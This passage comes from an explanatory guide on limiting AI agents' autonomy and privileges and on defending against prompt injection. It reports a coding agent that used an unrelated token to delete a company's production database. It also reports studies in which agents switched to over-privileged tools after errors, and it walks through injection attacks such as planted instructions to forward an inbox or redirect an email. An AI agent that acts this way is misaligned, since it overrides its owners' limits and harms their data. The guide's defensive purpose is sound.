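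| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | When would someone notice? | Evidence needed | Starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order record | Yes, unless the data leaves the shop | One customer, if the credential allows no more | Perhaps never, without a log | A check that the credential and the email limits work | 5, once both limits work |
| Draft a refund | Yes, by discarding it | None until someone acts on it | When the clerk reviews it | A sample of drafts compared with their tickets | 5, if the draft cannot trigger a payment |
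| Pay a refund | Only if the customer returns the money | The limit per payment, multiplied by the number of payments | When the shop next checks its accounts | A record of reviewed payments, plus prompt-injection tests | 4, with a clerk approving every payment |
| Delete an account | Only from a backup, if there is one | A customer's entire history | When the customer next logs in | Good test results would not make up for the other answers | 1, with an employee doing the deletion |

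The shop cannot take back information that the agent has sent to a stranger, so level 5 is suitable for reading records only while the agent can email nobody except the customer on the order. The agent can collect the information an employee needs for a deletion, but it should have no credential that lets it delete anything.

An agent's reach should be considered together with how quickly someone would detect a fault. Suppose a shop's agent can issue 60 refunds an hour and the payment service caps each one at $100. If the shop checks its accounts once a day, a fault could cost $144,000 before anyone notices. Capping the daily total at $2,000 would limit the loss to that amount, even if the model is no more reliable.

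The clerk's reviews can later justify a higher level for small refunds. If she carefully checks 300 proposed payments and finds no errors, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. That holds only if future tickets resemble the ones she checked, so it offers little protection against an attacker looking for a weakness. It also depends on her having read what she approved, and studies in mid-2026 measured how often reviewers miss dangerous actions.

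The agent will eventually need an action that is not on the list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises deployers to require explicit reauthorisation for anything outside the current task. Deployers should assess the new action separately, however well the agent has performed on the others.

### Least autonomy and combinations of agents

Setting autonomy levels one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Two recent proposals address excessive autonomy, but only one deals with combinations.

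*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications, which the software-security organisation OWASP released in December 2025. The risks include tool misuse and agents that mislead people into approving harmful actions. The security company Aikido calls the principle behind the list "least agency", which means giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. This is sensible advice, and the procedure above is one way to apply it.

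*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) examines what several agents could do together. One agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel's method is to map these connections and look for permissions that seem acceptable separately but add up to too much power.

The method arranges a company's resources in a tree and calculates the distance between any two of them as *m* × 2^−(2*D*+1), where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both and *m* is a sensitivity score between 1 and 2.

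In Parisel's example, one agent can write to wire transfers and to a queue that authorises software releases. Another reads that queue and has access to the release manifest. Finance and engineering meet one step below the top of the company, so *D* is 1. With a sensitivity score of 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Each agent stays within its own limit of 0.5, but the method flags the pair because one can authorise what the other can reach.

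The proposal is not ready to replace choosing an autonomy level. Parisel gives a constructed example but reports no test on a real company. The distance depends on where resources sit in the tree, so reading a database and deleting it get the same score, and the labels leave out financial loss. The method also does not account for how often an agent consults a person, which is how the five-level scale defines autonomy. Agents at levels 1 and 5 would get the same result if they had the same permissions and connections.

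Parisel's question is still worth asking by hand about a system with privilege separation. The model that fills in the shop's refund form can influence payments without holding the payment credential, so a clerk who approves payments should compare the form with the customer's original message.

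## Limiting what the agent can reach

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave the founder's account a day later. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. Together they describe this sequence:

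1. The agent, the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage on Railway.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account, including the power to delete volumes.
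5. The agent sent Railway a single deletion command. Nine seconds later the production data was gone, and so, it seemed, were the backups.

PocketOS reverted to a three-month-old copy and rebuilt recent bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On April 27 Crane wrote that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable.

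The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, which cover one workspace or one project, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Mondaq, in a legal commentary, wrongly calls the deletion command unauthenticated. The command that both companies published includes the token, and Railway's login check worked as designed when it let the agent in.

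Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it wrote a list of the safety rules it had broken, which the press called a confession. A language model produces such an answer from the question and the rest of its context, as it does any other text, so the answer is not a record of what led to the command. The agent also wrote that it had assumed the volume belonged to staging. That may be true, but confirming it would require logs.

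Whatever the cause, several ordinary restrictions would each have stopped the deletion.

| What happened | A restriction that would have stopped it there |
|---|---|
| The agent planned to delete a volume | None. Access limits cannot prevent a bad plan, only make it fail |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Keeping tokens in a password vault that the agent cannot open |
| The command reached Railway from the agent's machine | A network sandbox that blocks Railway's address |
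| Railway accepted a domain token for a deletion | A token that can change domains and do nothing else |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A delay before deletion takes effect |
| The backups seemed to go with it | Backups that the same token cannot touch |

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used did not. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another customer's data loss around April 13, a Railway employee explained that deletions through that interface were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to that interface.

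The workspace and project tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a program can act, but he does not mention limiting which operations it can perform. A project token used to manage a live site's domains might therefore also be able to delete the site's database. In that case, the customer has to rely on the vault, the network sandbox or the separate backups.

### Five levels of least privilege

Applying least privilege often means deciding which systems an agent can log in to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that an agent needs limits at five levels. The shop's refund agent shows what each level adds.

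An agent that answers refund tickets does not need to see a tool for deleting accounts. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) tests a system that hides risky tools until the task needs them and a trusted step has authorised them. In a simulated office with 100 tools, all of them visible, the agent could see 26 risky tools at each step, and a test agent programmed to obey any injected command carried out every attack. With the hiding system on, no attack succeeded, as expected from the design, since an agent cannot call a tool that the software withholds. The more informative result is that the agent still finished every task, though Iyer and Babu had built and labelled the tasks themselves.

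Access to a tool can depend on whether the agent needs it for the current step. For example, an agent that handles refunds needs the refund tool after it has found the order, but not while it is reading a stranger's message.

Permissions can limit the arguments of a tool call, which are details such as the recipient, the order number and the amount. Without such limits, an agent allowed to use the payment service can issue a $38,000 refund as well as a $38 one.

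Developers can limit how much data is returned to the agent. For example, an agent deciding on a refund needs the price and date of the order, but not the card number. If the agent never receives the card number, it cannot leak it.

If an agent asks a sub-agent to read a long complaint, the sub-agent should not also receive the ability to make payments. Developers cannot rely on the model to enforce this limit. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites tests in which models tended to give sub-agents more access to a shared workspace than the sub-agents needed.

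A policy for the refund agent that covers all five levels could be this short:

```
Anything not listed    refuse

read_ticket            this ticket only
read_order             only orders from the account that sent the ticket
                       returns item, price, date, email address, past refunds
read_refund_policy     always allowed
issue_refund           hidden until read_order has returned an order
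                       order:  the one just read
                       amount: at most the price minus past refunds,
                               and never above $100
                       total:  $2,000 a day across all tickets
                       held until a clerk approves
send_email             only to the address on the order,
                       at most three messages per ticket
sub-agents             read_ticket and read_refund_policy only
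```

The second rule works only if the shop uses its login system to identify the account that sent the ticket, because a customer can type anyone's order number into a message. Iyer and Babu found the same weakness in their own defence, which collapsed when they let injected text forge the information that unlocks a risky tool.

Tying the refund to the account behind the ticket also prevents the mix-up between the two customers called Nguyen. The agent can email only the customer whose order it has read, but the policy does not restrict what the agent writes.

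### Identities, credentials and sandboxes

These rules depend on the underlying systems to enforce them. If the payment service accepts a clerk's password and the agent can find that password, the agent can bypass the policy.

An agent that logs in as an employee can do everything the employee can, and the logs will not show which of them acted. If the agent has its own account, the company can give it fewer permissions and switch it off without locking anyone out. Someone has to create that account, review its permissions and close it when the project ends, and companies tend to neglect the reviews. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of the permissions they held.

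**Short-lived, narrow credentials.** Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one project on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The job needs two read-only tools. If the user connects the assistant with an older type of token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work in every project the user can open. GitHub can also issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named projects and permissions. Using them requires a service that issues and renews them. A token may still expire halfway through a job or remain valid after the job is done.

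Railway now points customers to a connection that keeps no token on disk and lets them choose which projects an agent can reach. The connection also offers a fixed set of tools, which limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set means an agent cannot go rogue is therefore too strong.

**Staging and production need separate credentials.** PocketOS had a staging environment, but it gave no protection once the agent held a token that worked in both. To separate them properly, a company also has to maintain a second system, fill it with invented customer data and keep it similar enough to production for test results to be meaningful.

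**File and network sandboxes.** *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a way to test coding agents while the operating system limits their network connections, file access and administrator powers. Each of the three can be set to open, restricted or locked. Before a run, a script tries to break every restriction and cancels the run if any of them fails to hold. Any company can copy that check. The main upkeep is updating the list of permitted files and addresses whenever the work changes. In these tests a blocked action returns an ordinary error, so an employee may spend time working out whether something is forbidden or broken.

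A sandbox does not protect files that have to be inside it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, and one was an old backup of credentials. Three of the agents deleted the backup. They had a legitimate reason to delete files in that folder because they had been asked to tidy it, so only a rule about that file, or a copy elsewhere, would have helped.

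Permissions also accumulate, and somebody has to find the ones that an agent no longer needs. *Aletheia* (2026) runs a coding task with every requested permission, then removes one permission at a time and repeats the task. If the result still passes its tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task. An agent with 12 permissions needs 13 runs per task, and the method can't show which permissions a yearly job needs unless someone includes that job among the tasks.

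### Agents that use more access than they need

Some of this work would be unnecessary if agents with broad access followed an instruction to use the narrowest tool that will do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether agents behave that way.

The researchers wrote 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and business. Each offered the agent six tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones. For instance, an agent asked about a calendar entry might choose between a tool that reads the calendar and one that opens the whole workspace, including emails. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task alone, so an agent never needed a high-privilege one. The researchers also made the low-privilege tools fail with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection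 errors. They counted a scenario as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns while it still had a low-privilege one left to try.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors made the behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 began with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one after trying a single low-privilege tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. The scoring is strict in counting this as a fault, since trying something else after two connection errors is understandable. But connection errors happen every day in production, and the PocketOS agent also looked for a more powerful credential after an error.

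Yang and colleagues then compared three remedies:

- **General safety training** did not carry over. Training that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%. The same model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.
- **Instructions** told the agent to prefer minimal privileges and to retry at the same level before moving up. They lowered the rate, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail.
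- **Training on privilege itself** rewarded the agent for finishing with low-privilege tools and penalised it for moving up too early. This brought Qwen3-8B down from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities.

The study tested the third remedy only on small models, and even then Qwen3-8B chose a tool with more privilege than the task needed in more than a quarter of scenarios. The scenarios were simulated, and the tools were interchangeable by design. In real systems the broad tool is often the only one that can do some part of the job, so these rates do not predict how often a deployed agent will overreach. They do weaken the case for granting broad access and trusting the agent's restraint. If the narrow tool is enough, a deployer can remove the broad one.

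### Enforcing a policy while the agent runs

The refund policy above works because the shop knows its five tool calls in advance. An agent with more varied work needs a policy that changes during the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for enforcing such a policy. The system sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules.

Each rule specifies a tool and the arguments it may be called with, and the software blocks any call the rules don't allow. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then compares the old and new rules using a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. A change that allows nothing new takes effect immediately. Any other change needs approval, so a hijacked model can propose more access for itself but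 can't grant it.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows one action, which is searching for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. This is an expansion, so it waits for approval.
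3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows so that it can post only to that name. No approval is necessary.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model falls for it and proposes a rule for sending email, the solver detects an expansion and the approver can refuse. The agent's attempt to send the inbox fails.
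5. The agent posts the summary and finishes the task.

Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks with prompt injections, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another set, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful on legitimate tasks in both sets. On AgentDojo, only 6% of policy changes needed approval.

In the example, Alice's email and the attacker's message both reached the agent as text, and both led to a request for more access. The solver can establish that a change grants new powers, but the approver has to decide whether the reason for it is good. The owner can set Progent to refuse every expansion, pass each one to a person, or approve them all automatically, which removes the protection.

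*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two other limits. Progent checks only tool calls, so it doesn't stop an attack that makes the agent give its user false information. Rules that people write by hand also tend to contain errors, and the software enforces a rule even when it is wrong.

Rules can also fail to cover what a coding agent does. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume with a typed command, which a rule allowing any command would have let through. Surapani and colleagues note that a check at the database or payment service is hard to bypass but often receives only a valid credential, while a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass. They recommend using several checks together, so the shop should set its $100 limit in both the payment service and the agent's policy.

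### When nobody can list the permissions in advance

The permissions a general assistant needs change from one request to the next. Granting it every permission abandons least privilege, but if the owner grants too few, the assistant will constantly request more.

One answer is to predict which permissions each request needs from its text. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested this on an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, weighting each permission by its risk. Limiting agents to the permissions their department might need removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a small language model to make the predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%.

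But the predictor also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks. The limit for practical use, set in advance, was 10%, and no version met it. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the smaller model. The test set had just 100 requests.

Other attempts involve the same trade-off. *PRISM* (2026) learns a set of roles from past tasks and assigns each new task to one. By the paper's measure, this cut the damage a hijacked agent could do to 15.9% of the level under full access, and agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. Asking the agent to set its own limits does not solve the problem either. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes AuthBench, a test in which coding agents write their own file-access rules. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP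 Agents* (2026) reports that authorisation errors remain widespread even among the most advanced models.

Parkinson and colleagues avoid prediction by granting access in steps. Their agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more, up to a maximum that its owner has set. Each loan expires, and the agent pays for it by the minute from a budget that slowly refills. Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and changing settings 9. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

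*cost* = (sum of the weights of everything borrowed) × 1 / (1 − *φ*)

where *φ* is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has. In their example the forbidden combination has three parts, namely untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out or change something. With one part present, *φ* is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two it is 3. The system refuses the third part at any price.

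Suppose the GitHub assistant has to repair a public project. It has read comments from strangers, so borrowing read access uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access adds a way to publish, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent trying to save units would find the fault first, borrow write access only for the fix, and then return it.

Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a comment contains instructions for the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private projects, one a minute, and then has too little budget left to borrow a ninth. When it tries to publish, the system blocks it because publishing would complete the forbidden combination. The block still applies after the loans expire, since the private code remains in the agent's context. About 18 minutes after the first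 loan, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight projects.

Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in this proposal for illustration, and nobody has yet shown that agents respond to such prices. Forbidding the combination protects the user even if agents do not respond to them. However, it can also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner makes an exception.

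The guarantee also requires every route to a system to pass through the component that lends access. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption. A forgotten token in a file, like the one at PocketOS, breaks it because the agent can use the token without borrowing access. A company that wants to grant access step by step therefore has to start by finding the credentials the agent can already reach.

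Researchers also lack an agreed way to compare these systems. Surapani and colleagues want tests to report how often a system refuses legitimate actions and how much work it makes for people, as well as how many attacks it stops. They consider an agent's ability to combine information one of the main unsolved problems. An assistant with permission to read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of the four reveals alone. Permissions on individual tools cannot prevent that, and proposals such as tracking where information came from are still at an early stage. For now, it is more dependable to avoid giving one agent all four sources.

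## Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

Narrow permissions help least when a job requires both reading untrusted text and taking actions that could do damage. The shop's refund agent must read whatever customers write, and some part of the system must be able to pay them. The shop can still split the agent into one component that reads tickets but cannot issue refunds, and another that issues refunds without ever reading the tickets. Engineers solved a similar problem for login servers more than twenty years ago.

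### Splitting a login server

OpenSSH is a program that lets people log in to a computer remotely. Anyone who can reach it over the network can send it data before proving who they are. It also needs superuser power, meaning control of the whole machine, to check passwords, sign with the machine's secret key and open sessions for users. When one process did all of this, a programming error in the code that handled incoming data could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

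Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how they divided the program. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. Until the user has logged in, it runs under an identity that nothing else uses and can access only an empty directory. A separate process, the monitor, keeps the superuser privileges. When the unprivileged process sends a request to the monitor, the monitor checks it against a short list of requests permitted at that stage of the login. If the request is not on the list, the monitor shuts down.

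The unprivileged process can make only narrow requests. For example, it needs a signature made with the secret key to prove the machine's identity. It can request the signature, but no request returns the key, so an attacker who takes over the process cannot steal the key by requesting it.

About two-thirds of OpenSSH's code, including outside libraries, runs without special privileges after the split. Provos and colleagues infer that about two-thirds of future programming errors will give an attacker no extra power, assuming errors are spread fairly evenly through the code. Past security holes are better evidence of the benefit. One was in a compression library, so no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found it, but the split would have contained it. Splitting the program meant changing about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds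 with the split and 0.767 without it, a difference within the measurement error.

"Privilege separation" is sometimes confused with "separation of privilege", the term Saltzer and Schroeder used in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) for a lock that needs two keys. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005) quotes their reasoning that different people or programs can hold the keys, so one deception is not enough to open the lock. That is closer to separation of duties, which the shop applies when a clerk must approve the agent's refund. Provos and colleagues based their split on least privilege instead.

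Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary also defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while making sure it cannot pass the data on, which is what the owner of an email agent wants.

### The email agent as a confused deputy

In the confused deputy problem, somebody with few privileges gets a program to misuse the program's privileges. The problem can also arise between two programs. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones. An app without permission to see the phone's location gets the location through the settings app, which uses its own genuine permission.

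An agent that reads email can make the same mistake. A stranger who emails the office manager has no right to read her inbox or send messages in her name, but her agent has permission to do both, and it reads the stranger's email. If the model treats a sentence in that email as an instruction, the mail server receives a permitted request with a valid credential. Surapani and colleagues point out that the agent needs authority to open the inbox, which contains text from people without that authority. Catching the attack would require identifying whose words prompted the request, which a login check does not do.

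*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) applies the term to email assistants and traces the danger to their mixing of trusted and untrusted text. Willison is a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds does not fully solve the problem, because following them is often part of its job. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising a software issue, finds that it depends on another issue and summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task.

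Training models to resist injections helps, but not enough to rely on. Ji and colleagues tested one such defence in a simulated smart home where guests could leave messages for the owner, and found that it was still practical for a guest to get the front door opened.

### Two rules of thumb

Since the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow, two rules limit what an injected instruction could achieve. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities:

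- "access to your private data"
- "exposure to untrusted content"
- a means to "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data"

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October of that year, allows an agent "no more than two" of these properties within a session:

- **A:** It can process "untrustworthy inputs", such as email from strangers.
- **B:** It can reach "sensitive systems or private data".
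- **C:** It can "change state or communicate externally", for example by deleting a file or sending a message.

Meta intends the rule to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injections reliably. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session with an empty context, the agent should not work autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

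Willison's rule is about data theft, while Meta's also covers damage. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete sensitive files, but cannot send anything out, satisfies Willison's rule but breaks Meta's.

The office manager's email agent fails both. It reads messages from anyone, searches her past correspondence and sends replies. She can fix this by removing any one of the three capabilities:

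| What she removes | How the agent then works | What she loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | It sees mail only from senders she has approved | Help with new suppliers | An attacker takes over an approved sender's account |
| Private data | It uses a separate mailbox with no archive and no access to other systems | Replies that draw on earlier orders | It sends false or unwanted messages from that mailbox |
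| Sending and changing | It drafts replies, and she sends them | The time it takes to read each draft | She sends a draft without reading it properly |

She should remove the agent's ability to send messages and make changes. She cannot choose who writes to her, and the agent needs her past correspondence to draft useful replies. She would still save time, since reading a draft is faster than writing one. To satisfy Meta's rule, she must also stop the agent from deleting or moving messages.

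Meta would also accept an agent that sends messages without review, but only to trusted recipients. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that restricting email to colleagues stops data from leaving the company, but an attacker could still use an injected message to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous.

An agent that cannot send messages can still leak private data through images and links in the text it writes. When a mail program displays an image from the web, it requests the image's address, which can contain private data. A link leaks data the same way if the user clicks it. The program that displays the agent's drafts and summaries should therefore block outside images and show links only to approved sites.

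A deployer can appear to satisfy both rules by counting each agent's capabilities separately. Ji and colleagues describe two Android apps, one with access to email credentials and the other with access to the internet, that combine their permissions. Two agents that can message each other could do the same, so a deployer should count their capabilities together. Memory can also undermine the rule, because an agent that loads notes from yesterday's session has a context that is not empty, and the notes may contain text that a stranger wrote.

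An agent can change which two properties it has during a session, as long as the change cannot give it all three. In Meta's example, an agent does research on the internet without access to private systems, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gains that access. Meta warns that the rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it should supplement least privilege, not replace it.

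The refund agent is harder to fix than the email agent. It has to read strangers' tickets, look up orders and pay refunds, so it needs all three of Meta's properties. The shop can have a clerk approve every payment, split the agent into parts, or do both.

### Willison's two models

Willison proposed such a split in 2023. A *privileged model* takes the user's requests and has the tools. A *quarantined model* reads untrusted text and has no tools. A *controller*, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the office manager asks for a summary of her latest email, they work as follows:

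1. The controller gives her request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1 and tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the request to the quarantined model.
4. The quarantined model writes a summary, which the controller stores as VAR2.
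5. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the manager, and the controller does so.

An instruction hidden in the email therefore reaches only the quarantined model. It could distort the summary but could not make that model send or delete anything. The quarantined model corresponds to the unprivileged process in OpenSSH, which OpenSSH's designers also assume an attacker may control.

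The privileged model may see an answer directly if software can check it completely. For instance, the shop could have a quarantined model sort each ticket into "damaged", "late", "wrong item" or "other", and have software reject any other output. A customer might get a ticket into the wrong category, but couldn't use the category to pass their own text to the privileged model.

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted, so if an attacker persuades the user to paste in some text, that text goes straight to the model with the tools.

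### One request through CaMeL

The two-model pattern also has a flaw that Willison did not notice. Researchers at Google DeepMind identified it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the CaMeL system. Willison (2025) explains the flaw using their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's email address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the steps, and the quarantined model looks for the address in the notes. But if an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the controller will then send the document there even though the plan was correct.

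*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same result formally. If the plan is fixed, an injection cannot add a tool call, but it can make an answer that the plan uses wrong. In one of its examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the system then sends as planned.

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds checks on the data. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from. For Bob's document, the program could look like this:

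```
notes    = get_meeting_notes("latest")
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = get_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Each part sees only some of the material and has only some of the power:

| Part | What it sees | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged model | The user's request, but not the notes, the address or the document | Write the program |
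| Quarantined model | The notes and one question at a time | Return an answer in the required form, such as an email address |
| Interpreter | The program, the values and their labels | Run each line, label the results, and check the policy before a tool call |
| Email tool | The recipient and the attachment | Send the message, if the interpreter makes the call |
| User | A call that the interpreter has held | Approve or refuse it |

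Suppose the policy allows an email only if the recipient is trusted. The interpreter fetches the notes and labels them as untrusted, because other people can edit them. The address and the title come from the notes, so they get the same label. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks the address. If it is on the user's list of trusted contacts, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise, it holds the message and asks her.

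The title could be wrong too, for example if an injection makes the quarantined model name the payroll file instead of the document Bob wanted. A label can also record who may read a piece of data, so the interpreter can refuse to send Bob the payroll file if its label excludes him. But if Bob is allowed to read both files, he may receive the wrong one.

Labels can also miss information that leaks through a choice the program makes. For example, a plan might send "Let's meet on Monday" if the notes mention a takeover and "Let's meet on Tuesday" if they do not. Neither message contains anything from the notes, but anyone who knows the plan can tell from the day whether the notes mention a takeover. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* formalizes this leak and concludes that labels that track data but not such choices are not enough for every plan. The interpreter would also have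 to label the choice and everything that depends on it.

The design may improve privacy. Finding an address in a text is easier than planning a task, so a small quarantined model on the user's own computer might be enough. The company that runs the privileged model would then never receive the user's emails.

Christodorescu and colleagues group CaMeL with FIDES, which also turns a request into a program that software can analyse. They note that both depend on tools whose calls have clear meanings. An interpreter can check a call to send an email, but a browser agent acts by moving a pointer and clicking, and a policy on clicks cannot distinguish "cancel" from "pay". Another system, ceLLMate, handles this by checking the messages the browser sends to websites.

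### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Many agents do not need a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that untrusted text must be unable to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

| Pattern | How it works | Example | What injected text can still do |
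|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Give a customer a link to her last order | Nothing through the results. Text in the request can cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Email today's calendar to the boss | Change the contents of the email |
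| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Find the invoices in a folder | Get its own document wrongly marked as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | Willison's two models | Summarise an email | Distort whatever the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes its plan as a program, as in CaMeL | Send Bob his document | Change values in the program, unless a policy catches them |
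| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Quote a price for a car | Influence the reply through the retrieved data |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several of these designs for an email and calendar assistant. They expect a fixed plan to make the assistant only slightly less useful, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger has written. But the plan needs some flexibility. For example, to tell the user's regular collaborators about her holiday, the agent must plan to message people it has not yet identified.

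Asking the same assistant's user to confirm each email would stop many attacks if she read each one carefully. But an injection could make the assistant hide data in a reply using invisible characters, which even a careful reader would miss. A deployer can have software remove these characters before the user sees the draft.

Map-reduce can lose information the task needs, as it did in Gringras's experiment, so a deployer who uses it for security should check that each worker receives enough information for its part of the task.

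The office manager's agent can trust her requests, but requests to the shop's agent are untrusted text because they come from customers, who are strangers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a furniture retailer's chatbot that runs only requests similar to ones on an approved list. This blocks unusual requests even when they are legitimate. They also advise the retailer to require a login so that customers can't access one another's orders.

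Combining these ideas, the shop could split its refund agent like this:

1. A quarantined model reads the ticket and fills in a form with one of the four categories and whether the customer wants a refund.
2. Ordinary software finds the customer's recent orders through her login, and she picks one from a list.
3. The software checks the price, the date and any earlier refunds, then prepares a payment.
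4. A clerk compares the form with the original ticket and approves or rejects the payment.
5. The payment service pays the approved amount.

No language model holds the payment credential in this design. Ordinary software can apply the refund policy's 30-day limit exactly by comparing dates. The model only works out what a customer's message is about, which ordinary software does badly.

### Results on AgentDojo

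Developers of these defences often test them on AgentDojo. This benchmark gives an agent ordinary jobs in simulated software, such as handling email, and plants injected instructions in the data that its tools return. The benchmark measures how many jobs the agent completes and how often it does what the attacker wanted. A defence needs good results on both, because an agent that refused every job would stop every attack without completing any work.

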